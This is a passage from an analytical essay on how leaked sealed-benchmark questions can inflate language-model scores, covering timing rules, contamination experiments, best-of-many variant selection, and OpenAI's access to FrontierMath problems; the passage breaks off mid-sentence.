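To apply this rule, an evaluator needs the date of the first exposure, counting pilot runs, hosted graders and questions pasted into a chat window. The evaluator also needs a date by which the weights were final. Providers rarely say when training stopped, but a model can't have trained on anything later than its release date, as Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) point out in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*. Most providers don't change the weights of a released version. Anthropic says in its developer documentation that model versions with the same snapshot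 date are identical on every platform and "do not change".

If a model snapshot was released before the evaluator sent the first question, sending the questions can't have affected its weights. The release date doesn't help an evaluator who tests a model before release, as Artificial Analysis did with Claude Fable 5, because the provider could in principle still be training it. The evaluator would then need the provider's assurance that the tested and released versions have the same weights. This rule doesn't cover retrieval or cross-session memory.

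A question sent after a model's published "knowledge cut-off", the date after which its information becomes unreliable, can still end up in its training data. Paleka and colleagues explain that the cut-off may apply only to pretraining, while the company goes on collecting material for post-training. For example, Microsoft's catalogue page *Llama 2 7b* says that the pretraining data for this model, which Meta released in 2023, ended in September 2022, but some of the tuning data was from as late as July 2023. A question that Meta received in spring 2023 would have been too late for pretraining but in time for tuning.

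Anthropic publishes two cutoff dates for some models. Its documentation describes Claude Sonnet 4.5's knowledge as most reliable up to January 2025, but the training data ran to July 2025. An evaluator who read only the first date would place the end of the training data six months too early.

*BioStudyBench* (2026), a test based on new biomedical studies, lists a published cut-off of 30 April 2026 for GPT-6 Astra, a September 2026 model from OpenAI. If an evaluator had sent OpenAI a sealed question that June, the cut-off would not rule out OpenAI's use of the question in post-training.

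Paleka and colleagues also tested whether a model had information about events after its stated training cut-off. OpenAI gave October 2023 as the cut-off for an August 2024 version of GPT-4o, and the model normally answered that it had no information about anything later. When the team told it that its cut-off was November 2023, it gave the correct date for a meeting between Joe Biden and Xi Jinping on 15 November. This suggests that its training data extended past the stated cut-off, but the team acknowledges that the press was already discussing a possible visit in October and that the model could have guessed the date. They recommend leaving a margin of a few months after the stated cut-off. As companies move their cut-offs closer to their release dates, adding that margin becomes more like using the release date itself.

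*Harness or Model?* (Arjmandi, 2026) shows how much work a careful version of this control takes. The study compared software for running coding agents, partly on contest problems published after every tested model's cut-off. Before collecting any scores, Arjmandi wrote down the cut-offs, took the latest one that applied, 31 January 2026, and added 30 days, so only problems published after 2 March were eligible. Before each stage, a program checked that the provider was serving the intended model, because a similarly named Gemini model had a March cut-off and a silent substitution would have ruined the control.

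The check also included asking each model for its cut-off, which turned out to be nearly useless. A DeepSeek model gave July 2023, October 2023 and July 2024 on different occasions. At one point the program was checking a different host from the one that ran the study, and Arjmandi had to correct it. Arjmandi claims only to have ruled out exposure that documented cut-offs can reveal. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) likewise calls choosing models by cut-off "a selection criterion, not proof" that their post-training data contain nothing later.

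Evaluators can also require developers to commit to a model before seeing any questions. Cruz and Aji (2026) propose an event with this rule in *LLM Olympiad*. For models with downloadable weights, the organisers would hold the files and run them, so nobody could change the model afterwards. For a hosted model, the developer would promise to keep the same version running. Cruz and Aji admit that this promise is not a technical guarantee, since a company could route requests through components that outsiders can't see. They would publish the hosted results separately as weaker evidence. The proposal is sensible, but they have not yet tried it.

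### How much a learned question adds

When the timing rule can't clear a model, it helps to know how much damage learned questions could do to its score. Let *a* be the model's true accuracy, meaning the share of questions it would get right without having learned any of them. Let *c* be the share of questions it has learned, and *g* the chance that learning a question turns a failure into a success. Then

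observed score = *a* + *c* · *g* · (1 − *a*)

The factor (1 − *a*) appears because learning can only help on questions that the model would otherwise get wrong. With *a* = 0.40, *c* = 0.5 and *g* = 0.6, the model would otherwise get 60 per cent of the questions wrong. It has learned half of these, and as a result answers 60 per cent of that half correctly. This adds 0.18, raising the observed score from 0.40 to 0.58, the same increase as in the 200-question example.

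Contamination of this size could reverse a ranking, since the model would beat an unexposed rival whose true accuracy is 0.55. But the same values of *c* and *g* would raise a model's accuracy from 0.90 to only 0.93, so a small rise in a high score is weak evidence that there was little contamination.

The formula also shows why a single score can't establish whether a model is contaminated. A score of 0.58 could come from an uncontaminated model with a true accuracy of 0.58, from the contaminated model above, or from a model with lower true accuracy that learned more. Small amounts of contamination are hard to detect. If *c* · *g* were 0.05, the model with a true accuracy of 0.40 would gain 3 points, while chance alone typically moves a score on 200 questions by about 3.5 points in either direction.

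An evaluator can rearrange the formula to find the lowest true accuracy consistent with an observed score, which may be all they need. Suppose there is good reason to think that a provider could have learned at most a tenth of the questions, perhaps because only those went through an unprotected account. Even if the model answered every learned question correctly, an observed score of 0.58 would mean a true accuracy of at least (0.58 − 0.10) / 0.90, or about 0.53.

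The formula assumes that the model learned easy and hard questions equally often, and that learning never makes its answers worse. But the provider's log contains the earlier model's answers, some of them wrong, and training on a wrong answer could make a later model repeat it. The value of *g* should be much higher if a hosted grader received the answer key. Only experiments can supply realistic values, and Trask and colleagues cite results in which inflation grew with the amount of contamination and the size of the model.

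### Gains that need no training on the questions

A provider can use a test to raise its model's score without training on any of the questions. If staff read the questions and notice that many concern, say, reaction rates in organic chemistry, they can commission a thousand new exercises on reaction rates. A search of the training data would not find the test questions. The model may have become better at reaction rates, but if the evaluator meant the questions to sample chemistry as a whole, the score now overstates the model's knowledge of chemistry.

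*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) measured an effect of this sort by training the same model on different mixtures of data, some of which included prompts from Chatbot Arena. With no Arena data, the model won 23.5 per cent of comparisons on ArenaHard, a separate test made from the same kind of prompts. When Arena data made up 70 per cent of the mixture, it won 49.9 per cent. The extra data did little for the model on other tasks, which suggests that much of the gain was specific to Arena-style questions. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, which competes on the Arena, and they disclose this.

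Scores can also reveal information about a hidden test. Kaggle contestants are in roughly the same position as a provider after a test run, because they can see the test questions but not the answers. *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) describes how a contestant can exploit the scores without any skill at the task. The contestant submits many sheets of random yes-or-no answers and keeps those that score at least half marks. On average, these sheets agree with the hidden answers slightly more often than chance. For the final entry, the contestant takes the majority answer to each question, which combines the slight advantages.

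Blum and Hardt simulated this on a set of 12,000 answers, 4,000 of which counted towards the public leaderboard. The leaderboard score kept improving with more submissions, while the score on the other 8,000 answers stayed at chance. Their remedy, the Ladder, shows a contestant a new score only if it beats that contestant's previous best by a clear margin, so contestants can't learn from small fluctuations.

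In *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015), Dwork, Feldman and colleagues produced the same problem through what looks like ordinary good practice. They generated 10,000 training examples and 10,000 holdout examples, gave each one 10,000 random attributes, and labelled it at random, so no program could do better than 50 per cent on new data. A simulated analyst looked for attributes that seemed to predict the label in the training set, used the holdout only to check that each one also worked there, and combined 500 of those that passed into a program. It scored over 63 per cent on the holdout.

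The checking caused the error, because it selected attributes that matched the holdout by luck. Dwork and colleagues designed Thresholdout to prevent this. If a result is about the same on both halves of the data, the analyst learns only that it holds up. If not, the analyst gets the holdout figure with random noise added.

A model provider probably can't do anything this extreme with a few published scores. A score on 120 yes-or-no questions is one of only 121 possible numbers, so the provider learns very little about the answer key from it. But a provider that has kept the questions doesn't need the evaluator's scores. Its staff can solve the questions, write their own key and test as many versions of a model as they like, without any of this appearing in the evaluator's records.

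### The best of 27

Companies normally choose between versions of a model before releasing one, but picking the version with the highest score partly selects for luck. Singh and colleagues counted Meta's 27 private Llama 4 variants and found another 16 on the Arena's leaderboard for models that handle images. They couldn't see the variants' scores, so nobody outside Meta and the Arena knows how much choosing among them helped Meta's score.

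A simple calculation shows roughly how large the effect could be on a sealed test. On 120 questions, a variant with a true accuracy of 50 per cent will typically score about 4.6 points above or below 50 by chance. If a company tests 27 such variants and they make their mistakes independently, the best score will on average be about twice that far above 50, a gain of about 9 points. The company would then report 59 per cent for a model no better than the other 26.

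In practice the gain is likely to be smaller, because similar models make similar mistakes. If the 120 questions happen to suit one variant, they probably suit all of them, and picking the best variant gains nothing from shared luck. Mania, Miller and colleagues (2019), in *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse*, examined 66 programs that label photographs in the ImageNet collection. On average, two programs were both right or both wrong on 85 per cent of the images, compared with the 62 per cent expected if their errors were independent. This works out at a correlation of about 0.6, which would reduce the gain from choosing the best of 27 variants from 9 points to just under 6.

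Variants of one language model are probably more alike than that. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that when two related Llama models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 97 per cent of the time. More accurate models also tended to have more strongly correlated errors. If the correlation among the 27 variants were 0.9, the expected gain would be only about 3 points.

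Correlated errors help explain why years of reuse have damaged public benchmarks less than the theory allows. When Blum and Hardt applied the Ladder to 1,785 submissions from a Kaggle contest, the ranking barely changed because there had been little overfitting to remove. Test size also matters. ImageNet's usual test set has 50,000 images, and the best of 27 equally good, independent models would gain less than half a point on it by chance. Sealed tests for language models often have only a few hundred questions, so they have much less protection.

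Chatbot Arena also lacks the protection of a shared test, because different variants get different prompts and voters. Singh and colleagues showed this by entering two identical copies of a small Cohere model. They scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. The difference was well within the margin of error, but a company that published only the higher score would have gained four places through luck. Two versions of a larger model, both serious candidates for release, scored 1,059 and 1,097. That gap may include a real difference in quality as well as luck.

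Cruz and Aji point out that keeping the questions secret would not stop this kind of selection. A company could submit many versions to an evaluator and publish the best result without reading the test. The evaluator can prevent that by limiting the number of entries or publishing every score. But once the company has the questions, it can make the same selection privately, where neither measure applies.

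### Why the test is no longer blind

Before a provider receives a sealed test, the evaluator can show from its own records that the provider had no access. The files were on the evaluator's computer, and the logs show that nobody sent them out. The evaluator doesn't need to know how the provider trains its models.

After exposure, the same records show only what the evaluator sent and when. They can still rule out training on those questions for a snapshot that was already on sale, but for a later model, only the provider has the evidence about storage, training, staff access and private scoring. Trask and colleagues stress that contracts and promises not to log prompts still depend on trust, and that even a well-meaning company could let test questions into its training data by accident. They have an interest in saying this because they are developing an alternative, but the point is sound.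 Even an honest provider can't easily prove that nothing happened.

This is why a strict definition of a blind test depends on access to the questions and not on proof of misuse. In the earlier example of company A, the evaluator of the September model can write only that A received the questions in March, under a contract that forbade training on them, and that there is no sign that A broke it. The new score may be accurate, but the case for it now depends partly on trusting A to have kept the contract.

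## Experiments that put test questions into training

If company A let the log of a sealed test into its training data, whether by accident or in breach of its contract, nobody outside A could see how the questions affected its next model. But researchers can train models they control with and without test questions in the data, then compare the scores. The results give realistic values for the score formula's *g*, the chance that learning a question turns a wrong answer into a right one.

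### A maths test mixed into pretraining

Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026), in *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, trained models from scratch on web text mixed with zero to 3,162 full copies of MATH, a public test of 5,000 competition problems. Each copy included the worked solutions. The models came in five sizes, from 34 million to 344 million parameters. The researchers trained a separate model for each combination of size and number of copies, and used the models with zero copies as the control group.

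Models trained on ten or fewer copies of MATH did about as well as the control group, which solved almost none of the problems. At around 100 copies, scores jumped to near the maximum. A hundred copies come to about 140 million tokens (words or pieces of words), roughly 2 per cent of the text used to train the largest model.

The team then reworded the problems without changing the numbers, and separately changed the numbers without changing the wording. Scores on both versions were almost zero at every reported dose, so the models had memorised solutions and had not become better at maths.

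A single copy did leave a trace, though not a visible one in the scores. Schaeffer and colleagues also measured the models' loss on the reference solutions, which is lower when a model gives the correct next token a higher probability. They fitted the curve

loss = *E* + *C*₀ · *C*^(−*α*)

where *C* is the computing power used in training and *E* is the loss that would remain however much computing power one added. For uncontaminated models *E* was 3.594, equivalent to giving the correct token a typical probability of about 3 per cent. With 316 copies it was 0.035, or about 97 per cent. Almost every model trained on even one copy had a lower loss than the supposed limit for uncontaminated models. That limit is an extrapolation from five small models, so it shouldn't carry much weight. But the lower loss does suggest that a model can retain something from one copy without solving noticeably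 more problems.

### Why long solutions are hard to recite

A model that relies on memory has to reproduce the whole solution without error. If it picks the memorised token 99 per cent of the time, it will reproduce a 100-token solution correctly about 37 per cent of the time and a 400-token solution only about 2 per cent of the time.

In the MATH experiment, the models became more certain further into a solution. Schaeffer and colleagues describe the loss at token *t* as *E* + *A* · *t*^(−*α*), with new values for the constants. If *E* is clearly above zero, the chance of reciting a whole solution falls exponentially with its length. If *E* is close to zero and *α* is above 1, certainty grows faster than the errors add up, and the model can recite solutions of any length. If *E* is close to zero but *α* is lower, the model can recite fairly long solutions but eventually fails.

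This makes memorised solutions sensitive to temperature, a setting that controls how often a model picks a token other than the most likely one (at zero, never). Among models trained on 316 copies, raising the temperature from 0 to 1 cut the largest one's accuracy by about 45 per cent on solutions of up to 100 tokens, and by nearly 100 per cent on solutions of 400 tokens. With 1,000 copies, accuracy over the whole test fell by a factor of 40, compared with about two for lightly contaminated models.

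The team calls a high temperature a "truth serum", but it would probably work less well on a commercial model. The small models couldn't do the maths, so they couldn't recover from an error in reciting a memorised solution. A capable model could reason its way back to the solution. It might also have memorised only the final answer, which in many sealed tests is a single number.

### Multiple choice and the single copy

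A multiple-choice test requires much less memory, because the model only has to give the right option a higher probability than the others. Bordt, Srinivas and colleagues (2024), in *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?*, trained models of up to 1.6 billion parameters on text containing questions from seven such tests. They kept 10,000 questions out of the training data as a control and inserted others, with the correct answers, between 4 and 144 times. Like the MATH models, these had about 20 training tokens per parameter. The table gives their accuracy in per cent:

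| Model size | Questions kept out | 4 copies | 12 copies | 144 copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 124 million | 42.2 | 48.1 | 56.9 | 96.5 |
| 350 million | 44.7 | 55.7 | 69.9 | 95.5 |
| 774 million | 49.2 | 64.8 | 81.3 | 96.1 |
| 1.6 billion | 52.1 | 67.6 | 82.3 | 95.4 |

Four copies added between 6 and 16 points here, though that was too few to affect MATH scores. In the score formula, *g* was about 0.1 for the smallest model and 0.3 for the largest, so the larger model benefited more from the same number of copies.

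Bordt and colleagues also tried adding a single copy of each test question to the training data. This often changed accuracy by one or two points, too close to the margin of error to be useful, so they left single copies out of the main experiments. From the four-copy results, they estimated that one copy could raise accuracy by as much as three points.

*Hubble* (2025) provides more direct evidence, using a set of models of up to 8 billion parameters built for studying memorisation. Models trained on 100 billion tokens that included a single copy of the test questions were more accurate than standard models trained without them on PopQA, a test of short factual questions, and on the multiple-choice tests HellaSwag and PIQA. Accuracy on other questions from the same tests improved little or not at all, and accuracy on unseen WinoGrande questions fell. A model trained on paraphrased MMLU questions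 also failed to answer the originals.

One copy of a test in the pretraining data can raise a model's score, mainly when the answers are multiple choice or only a few words long. There is no good evidence that it does so on tests that require long written solutions.

### What later training erases, and what it brings back

A question that enters the training data early may no longer affect the model's answers by the time the provider releases it. Bordt and colleagues trained a 124-million-parameter model on test questions, then continued training it on fresh text for five times the standard amount for a model of that size. Afterward, it did no better on questions that had appeared 144 times in its training data than on questions that had never appeared. When they repeated the same 100 million tokens instead of using fresh text, the model's memory of the questions weakened but never disappeared.

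The researchers then inserted four copies of each of four tests into the training data of a partly trained OLMo-7B, an open model with about 7 billion parameters. Accuracy rose by an average of 17 percentage points over the uncontaminated model. After 13 per cent of the remaining training, 87 per cent of that gain had gone, although about 2 points remained on two of the tests. The 7-billion-parameter model needed about six times as much new text to forget as the 1-billion-parameter version, roughly the ratio of their sizes.

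Weight decay, a standard setting that shrinks all the weights slightly at every training step, explains part of this forgetting. Each step multiplies the contribution of earlier updates by (1 − *γλ*), where *γ* is the learning rate and *λ* the decay setting, so old updates gradually fade. Bordt and colleagues estimated from the settings for Meta's Llama 3 405B that the finished model had probably forgotten the first 10 per cent of its training data. The estimate doesn't show that the model forgot any of the other 90 per cent, but models in their experiments forgot faster than this calculation predicts.

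Schaeffer and colleagues found a similar dilution on MATH. Extra training on fresh text reduced the loss of uncontaminated models but increased it for heavily contaminated ones. Supervised fine-tuning, in which a developer trains a model on chosen examples of good answers, had the same effect. Fine-tuning on MATH's separate training problems lowered the test loss of models that had received fewer than ten copies of the test set and raised it for those that had received more. The heavily contaminated models learned some maths but also lost memorised solutions, which had lowered their test loss more than the new learning did.

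A more recent experiment suggests that forgetting is less complete. In *The Impact of Post-training on Data Contamination*, Kocyigit and Yildirim (2026) gave four open models, with between 0.5 and 4 billion parameters, 25 billion tokens of further pretraining. The first 2 billion tokens included five copies each of GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, and MBPP, a set of short programming tasks. Control copies of the same models received the extra pretraining without the tests. The contaminated models' scores rose sharply, then fell until they almost matched those of the controls.

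Kocyigit and Yildirim then post-trained the models on only clean problems, using either supervised fine-tuning or reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and training makes the successful attempts more likely. The difference nevertheless returned, and the contaminated models beat their clean counterparts by more than 2 points in all but one of the reported cases, and by as much as 4 points.

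These differences are small. GSM8K has about 1,300 test questions, so chance alone could produce a 2-point gap between two equally good models, and the error bars don't include variation between training runs. The gap is more convincing because it appeared in both model families and on both kinds of task. After fine-tuning, the contaminated models had almost no advantage on GSM-Plus, an altered version of GSM8K, which suggests that they were using memorised material. After reinforcement learning, they also had an advantage on the altered test, though a smaller one, so some of that gain may have been real skill.

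### Questions without answers

The experiments so far trained models on correct answers along with the questions. A provider's log of an ordinary test run contains only the questions and the model's attempted answers. Balloccu and colleagues argued that training on such a log could still raise scores, relying on Shi and Lipani's *Don't Stop Pretraining?* (2023).

Shi and Lipani tested RoBERTa models of 125 and 355 million parameters on tasks such as judging whether a film review is positive. They trained a model on a few labelled examples and used it to guess the labels of unlabelled texts. They then added those texts, with instructions and the guessed labels, to the training data of a fresh model. This raised accuracy by as much as 20.1 points over models that skipped the step. Adding the texts without instructions or labels was much less reliable, and it lowered accuracy by 9.2 points on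 the task where the full method had gained 20.1 points.

The training data here resembles a provider's log in that the labels were a model's own guesses, but the unlabelled texts came from the tasks' training sets, not their test sets. The experiment therefore shows that such material can make a model better at a task, but not that the model gains a special advantage on the questions it trained on.

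Dubey (2024), in *Evaluating the fairness of task-adaptive pretraining on unlabeled test data*, tested whether pretraining a model on test texts without their labels affects its test accuracy, using 25 text-classification tasks. He gave one copy of a model extra pretraining on the test texts and another copy extra pretraining on the same amount of similar text from outside the test. He then trained both on the same 50 or 100 labelled examples and compared their test accuracy. For BERT and GPT-2, two older language models, he repeated this with thousands of random selections of data.

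Extra pretraining on outside text raised average accuracy by 2 to 6 points. Pretraining on the test texts instead gave results within half a point of those. Training twice as long on the texts did not change this comparison. Dubey also tried a larger model, Mistral 7B, with texts that included task instructions, and again found no sign of inflated scores.

This is the best evidence here that questions alone, used as ordinary pretraining text, do little to inflate a score. Most of the benefit came from text of the right kind, which a provider could get elsewhere. But a short classification task is very different from a hard maths problem, and Dubey didn't include any model's attempted answers in the training text.

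### Reinforcement learning without an answer key

Reinforcement learning makes questions without answers more useful, because the developer needs only a way to mark the model's attempts, not a worked solution. Software tests can do this for programming tasks. For maths, Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *TTRL*, had the model attempt each question 64 times, treated its most common answer as correct, and rewarded the attempts that gave that answer.

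They did this directly on test questions, going through the 2024 edition of AIME, an American maths contest, 80 times. Qwen2.5-Math-7B improved from 12.9 to 40.2 per cent on AIME. After separate training on MATH-500, it improved from 46.7 to 83.4 per cent on that test, close to the result from reinforcement learning with the true answers. Llama 3.1 8B made smaller gains, from 4.6 to 10.0 per cent on AIME and from 48.6 to 63.7 per cent on MATH-500. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, Qwen2.5-Math-7B got slightly worse.

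This works even though the majority is often wrong, because most of the rewards can still be correct. On AIME, the model's most common answer was initially correct for only 37 per cent of questions, but 92 per cent of the rewards were correct. When the majority was wrong, the model's wrong answers were so scattered that most of them didn't match it, and they rightly got no reward. The 92 per cent slightly overstates how good the rewards were, though, because correct answers to those questions got no reward either.

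Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, explain the limit mathematically for questions with two possible answers. If *p* is the chance that one attempt is correct, the chance that the majority of *m* attempts differs from the model's usual answer is at most

exp(−2*m*(*p* − ½)²)

With 65 attempts, the majority will be wrong less than 1 per cent of the time if *p* = 0.7 and more than 70 per cent of the time if *p* = 0.4. When *p* = 0.4, more attempts make a wrong majority more likely, and the model can't correct this without outside help. Zuo and colleagues saw a related pattern when they trained a smaller Qwen model separately on each difficulty level of MATH-500. Accuracy rose by 45 points on the easiest problems and by 17 on the hardest.

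Some of the Qwen results may also reflect earlier contamination. In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found signs that Qwen2.5's pretraining data included older maths tests such as MATH-500. On new problems that couldn't have leaked, accurate rewards improved the model steadily, but random or incorrect ones did not. Reinforcement learning on an old test may therefore have helped Qwen recall solutions it had memorised, which couldn't happen with a newly written sealed test.

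Zuo and colleagues mainly compared each model with its untrained version, so their gains include whatever it would have learned from any set of maths problems. Training on one test also improved the scores on the others, which suggests that a good part of the gain was general. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models*, provide the missing control. They put half the questions from six maths and science tests into supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or both, and also trained models on other problems only. For fine-tuning, they paired the test questions with answers written by a stronger model. The average scores, in per cent, were:

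| Fine-tuning data | Reinforcement learning data | Qwen2.5 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other problems only | None | 38.4 | 33.3 |
| Other problems only | Other problems only | 40.5 | 35.4 |
| Other problems only | Test questions included | 39.7 | 37.6 |
| Test questions included | None | 47.2 | 40.7 |
| Test questions included | Other problems only | 45.6 | 41.7 |

Fine-tuning on the test questions added about 9 points for Qwen and 7 for Llama. Using them in reinforcement learning made no significant difference compared with using other problems. The runs were short, so they don't rule out an effect from training on a small test 80 times. But they do suggest that a provider who trains briefly on a large mixture of problems gains little if a few of them are sealed test questions.

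Test questions get into post-training data by accident. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), a technical report on Nvidia's open models, describes how Nvidia searched this data for questions from 30 benchmarks. Nvidia removed 14,793 fine-tuning samples and 5,878 reinforcement learning samples, about 0.09 per cent of the data. The removed samples matched 6 per cent of the benchmark questions.

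### How closely this resembles a provider's log

Of these experiments, fine-tuning on test questions with a stronger model's answers is probably the closest to what a provider could do with a log, and it wouldn't require the evaluator's answer key. The log contains only the tested model's own answers, which are wrong on the questions where a later model has the most to gain. A provider would do better to have its newest model answer the logged questions again, but that would be a deliberate step rather than an accidental leak.

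The number of copies is also hard to compare. Repeated runs leave several copies of each question in the log, each with a different attempt, and the provider may not remove the duplicates. Logged conversations also look more like post-training data than like web pages. Post-training comes late, so there may be little later training to reduce the questions' effect. In Wang, Li and colleagues' experiment, models fine-tuned on the test questions were still 5 or 6 points ahead after further reinforcement learning on other problems.

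Greater model size could increase or decrease the effect. In the multiple-choice experiments, larger models gained more from each copy and needed more fresh text to forget it, but companies also train their largest models on far more text. The MATH models had to reproduce an entire solution to score, whereas a leading commercial model might need only a hint. Results from a 344-million-parameter model therefore don't show that ten copies are harmless in a commercial one.

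A provider could measure how training on test questions affects its own models' scores. *Correcting test set contamination by spiking the training data* (2026) proposes planting calibration questions in the training data at known doses and using the model's results on them to correct its score on a contaminated test. The study simulated this with Hubble's 8-billion-parameter models on 500-question tests in which 30 per cent of the questions were contaminated. A provider could calibrate with public questions, so it wouldn't need to use the sealed ones. An outside evaluator can't do this, because it requires control of the training data.

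## Scores on questions the provider had and questions it lacked

An outside evaluator can't plant questions in a provider's training data, but it can give the provider one part of a test, hold back the rest, and compare scores on the two parts. If both parts are equally hard and the provider's models learned from the part it received, they should score higher on that part. The best-documented case is FrontierMath, a set of several hundred difficult mathematics problems from the research institute Epoch AI. OpenAI paid for the problems and received most of the solutions.

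### How OpenAI came to own the problems

Epoch AI announced FrontierMath in November 2024 as a set of unpublished problems, and many people assumed that no AI company had them. On 20 December, OpenAI announced its o3 model and reported that the model had solved about 25 per cent of FrontierMath. The same day, Epoch AI updated its paper to thank OpenAI for supporting the work.

Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* explained in January 2025 that OpenAI had commissioned and owned 300 problems. OpenAI had the problems and solutions, except the solutions to a set of 50 that Epoch AI was still preparing. Epoch AI could test any company's models and publish the results, but needed OpenAI's written permission to show the problems to anyone else.

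Many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems did not know about OpenAI's involvement. Epoch AI had asked them to keep their work secret, telling them not to email about the problems or use online editors. The contract required OpenAI's consent before Epoch AI could publicly disclose the company's involvement, but Epoch AI acknowledged that the contract did not stop it from telling contributors that an AI company was paying. Epoch AI told some of them this, without naming the company.

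Epoch AI also said it had a verbal agreement that OpenAI would not train on the material. Critics wanted this in writing, though one contributor pointed out that nobody outside OpenAI could check a written promise either. A promise not to train would still let OpenAI use the problems to choose between versions of a model. OpenAI said it had not used FrontierMath to guide the development of o1 or o3.

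Epoch AI's lead mathematician, Elliot Glazer, believed OpenAI's o3 score. But The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3* quotes him as saying that Epoch AI could not vouch for the score until it had tested the model on the held-back set.

When Epoch AI ran its own tests of o3, the results differed from OpenAI's. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* suggests that OpenAI may have used better software around the model or more computing power per question. OpenAI also used an early set of 180 problems, while Epoch AI used a later set of 290. Because of these differences, comparing the two scores can't show whether o3 benefited from OpenAI's access.

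### What OpenAI had and what it lacked

FrontierMath has four levels of difficulty. Tiers 1–3 run from undergraduate problems to ones for advanced graduate students, and Tier 4 is research-level mathematics. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* gives OpenAI's exact access to the unpublished problems:

| | Problems | Statements OpenAI had | Solutions OpenAI had | Held back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
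| Tiers 1–3 | 290 | 290 | 237 | 53 solutions |
| Tier 4 | 48 | 28 | 28 | 20 statements and their solutions |

For the 53 problems in Tiers 1–3 whose solutions were held back, OpenAI had the questions but no answer key, much like a provider after an ordinary API test. Comparing scores on these problems with scores on the other 237 can show whether having the solutions helped, but not whether having the questions helped, because OpenAI had all the questions. If OpenAI had used its best model to solve all 290 problems and trained the next one on the results, scores might have risen equally on both sets.

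Tier 4 began as a cleaner comparison because OpenAI had neither the statements nor the solutions for 20 of the problems. But Epoch AI had to send those statements to OpenAI to test its models. After the first test, OpenAI's servers had received all 48 statements, so for later models the comparison is again between problems for which OpenAI had solutions and problems for which it had only statements.

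Epoch AI also sent many questions repeatedly. Its *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* (2025) describes 32 runs of GPT-5 on Tiers 1–3 and 20 of o4-mini, another OpenAI model. Epoch AI then picked ten problems that no model had solved and ran GPT-5 on each another 100 times.

*New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that Epoch AI entered some Tier 4 questions by hand on the ChatGPT website to test GPT-5.2 Pro, because the API kept timing out. *FrontierMath Tier 4* explains that Epoch AI had already typed the problems into the web apps of OpenAI, Google and xAI to test three models that had no API at the time. Consumer terms can allow training on users' inputs unless they opt out. Neither post mentions the type of account or its data settings, so it is unclear whether OpenAI could have trained on the 20 held-back problem statements.

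GPT-5.2 Pro's weights were final before its own test, but the earlier session in ChatGPT took place before OpenAI released that model. An evaluator therefore can't treat the held-back Tier 4 problems as unseen by GPT-5.2 Pro or any later OpenAI model, even though OpenAI never received Epoch AI's solutions to them.

### What the scores show

Epoch AI has published separate results for several OpenAI models on the questions OpenAI had and the questions it lacked. For GPT-5 Pro, the table combines two runs and counts a problem as solved if the model solved it in either run. The counts for Tiers 1–3 come from Epoch AI's rounded percentages.

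| Model | Part of the test | OpenAI had the solutions | Epoch AI held them back |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Pro | Tier 4 | 3 of 28 (11%) | 5 of 20 (25%) |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | Tier 4 | 5 of 28 (18%) | 10 of 20 (50%) |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | Tier 4 | 7 of 28 (25%) | 11 of 20 (55%) |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | Tiers 1–3 | 123 of 237 (52%) | 22 of 53 (42%) |

In Tier 4, all three models did better on the problems whose solutions OpenAI lacked, the opposite of what contamination would produce. Epoch AI concluded from GPT-5.2 Pro's result that there was "no evidence of over-fitting". That is fair, but those problems may be easier, which could hide a boost from contamination on the others. The three results also come from the same 48 problems, so they are much weaker evidence than three independent results would be.

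GPT-5.4 Pro solved 18 of the 48 problems. If those successes had fallen at random among the problems, a split at least as unlikely as 7 and 11 would have occurred about 7 per cent of the time (Fisher's exact test, *p* = 0.07). The simpler *z* test, without a correction for small samples, gives about 0.03. Researchers conventionally call a result significant when *p* is below 0.05, so the difference is significant by the *z* test but not by Fisher's. Epoch AI called the difference not significant, which agrees with Fisher's test, the safer choice for samples this small.

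For GPT-5.2 Pro, Fisher's test gives a *p* of about 0.03, which would count as significant, but the model did better on the held-back problems. The result may also depend on two problems that Epoch AI found to be faulty during the evaluation and credited to the model after correcting them. If both were in the held-back set, the model would have scored 8 of 20 there without the corrections, and *p* would have been about 0.11.

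A low *p* in this direction probably means that the two sets differ in difficulty. Lacking the problems could help a provider's model in one way. A provider can search its training data only for questions it has, so OpenAI could have removed text resembling the 28 problems it received and left in text resembling the other 20. The effect would probably be small, since original research problems have few close copies.

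In Tiers 1–3, GPT-5.4 Pro did 10 points better on the problems whose solutions OpenAI had, as one would expect if it had learned some of them. The usual 95 per cent interval for a difference between two scores is

*p*₁ − *p*₂ ± 1.96 · √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)/*n*₁ + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)/*n*₂)

The scores were 52 per cent on the 237 questions the provider had and 42 per cent on the 53 held back, so the interval for the difference runs from about −5 to +25 points. Epoch AI again reported no significant difference, which is correct, but a boost of 20 points would also fit these results. With so few held-back questions, the true difference would have to be about 21 points for the test to have a four-in-five chance of detecting it, and about 40 points in Tier 4.

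Even a 10-point boost on 237 of the 290 problems would raise the overall score by about 8 points. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.5* gives GPT-5.4 Pro 50.0 per cent on Tiers 1–3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 43.8 per cent and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro 36.9 per cent. Subtracting 8 points would put GPT-5.4 Pro slightly behind Claude, but this is only right if the 53 held-back problems are as hard as the rest. If they are harder, Claude probably did worse on them too.

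### Using other companies' models as a control

Claude's scores on the two parts would help settle this, because Anthropic had none of the solutions. A gap in Claude's scores could come from difficulty or chance, but not from access to the solutions. For OpenAI,

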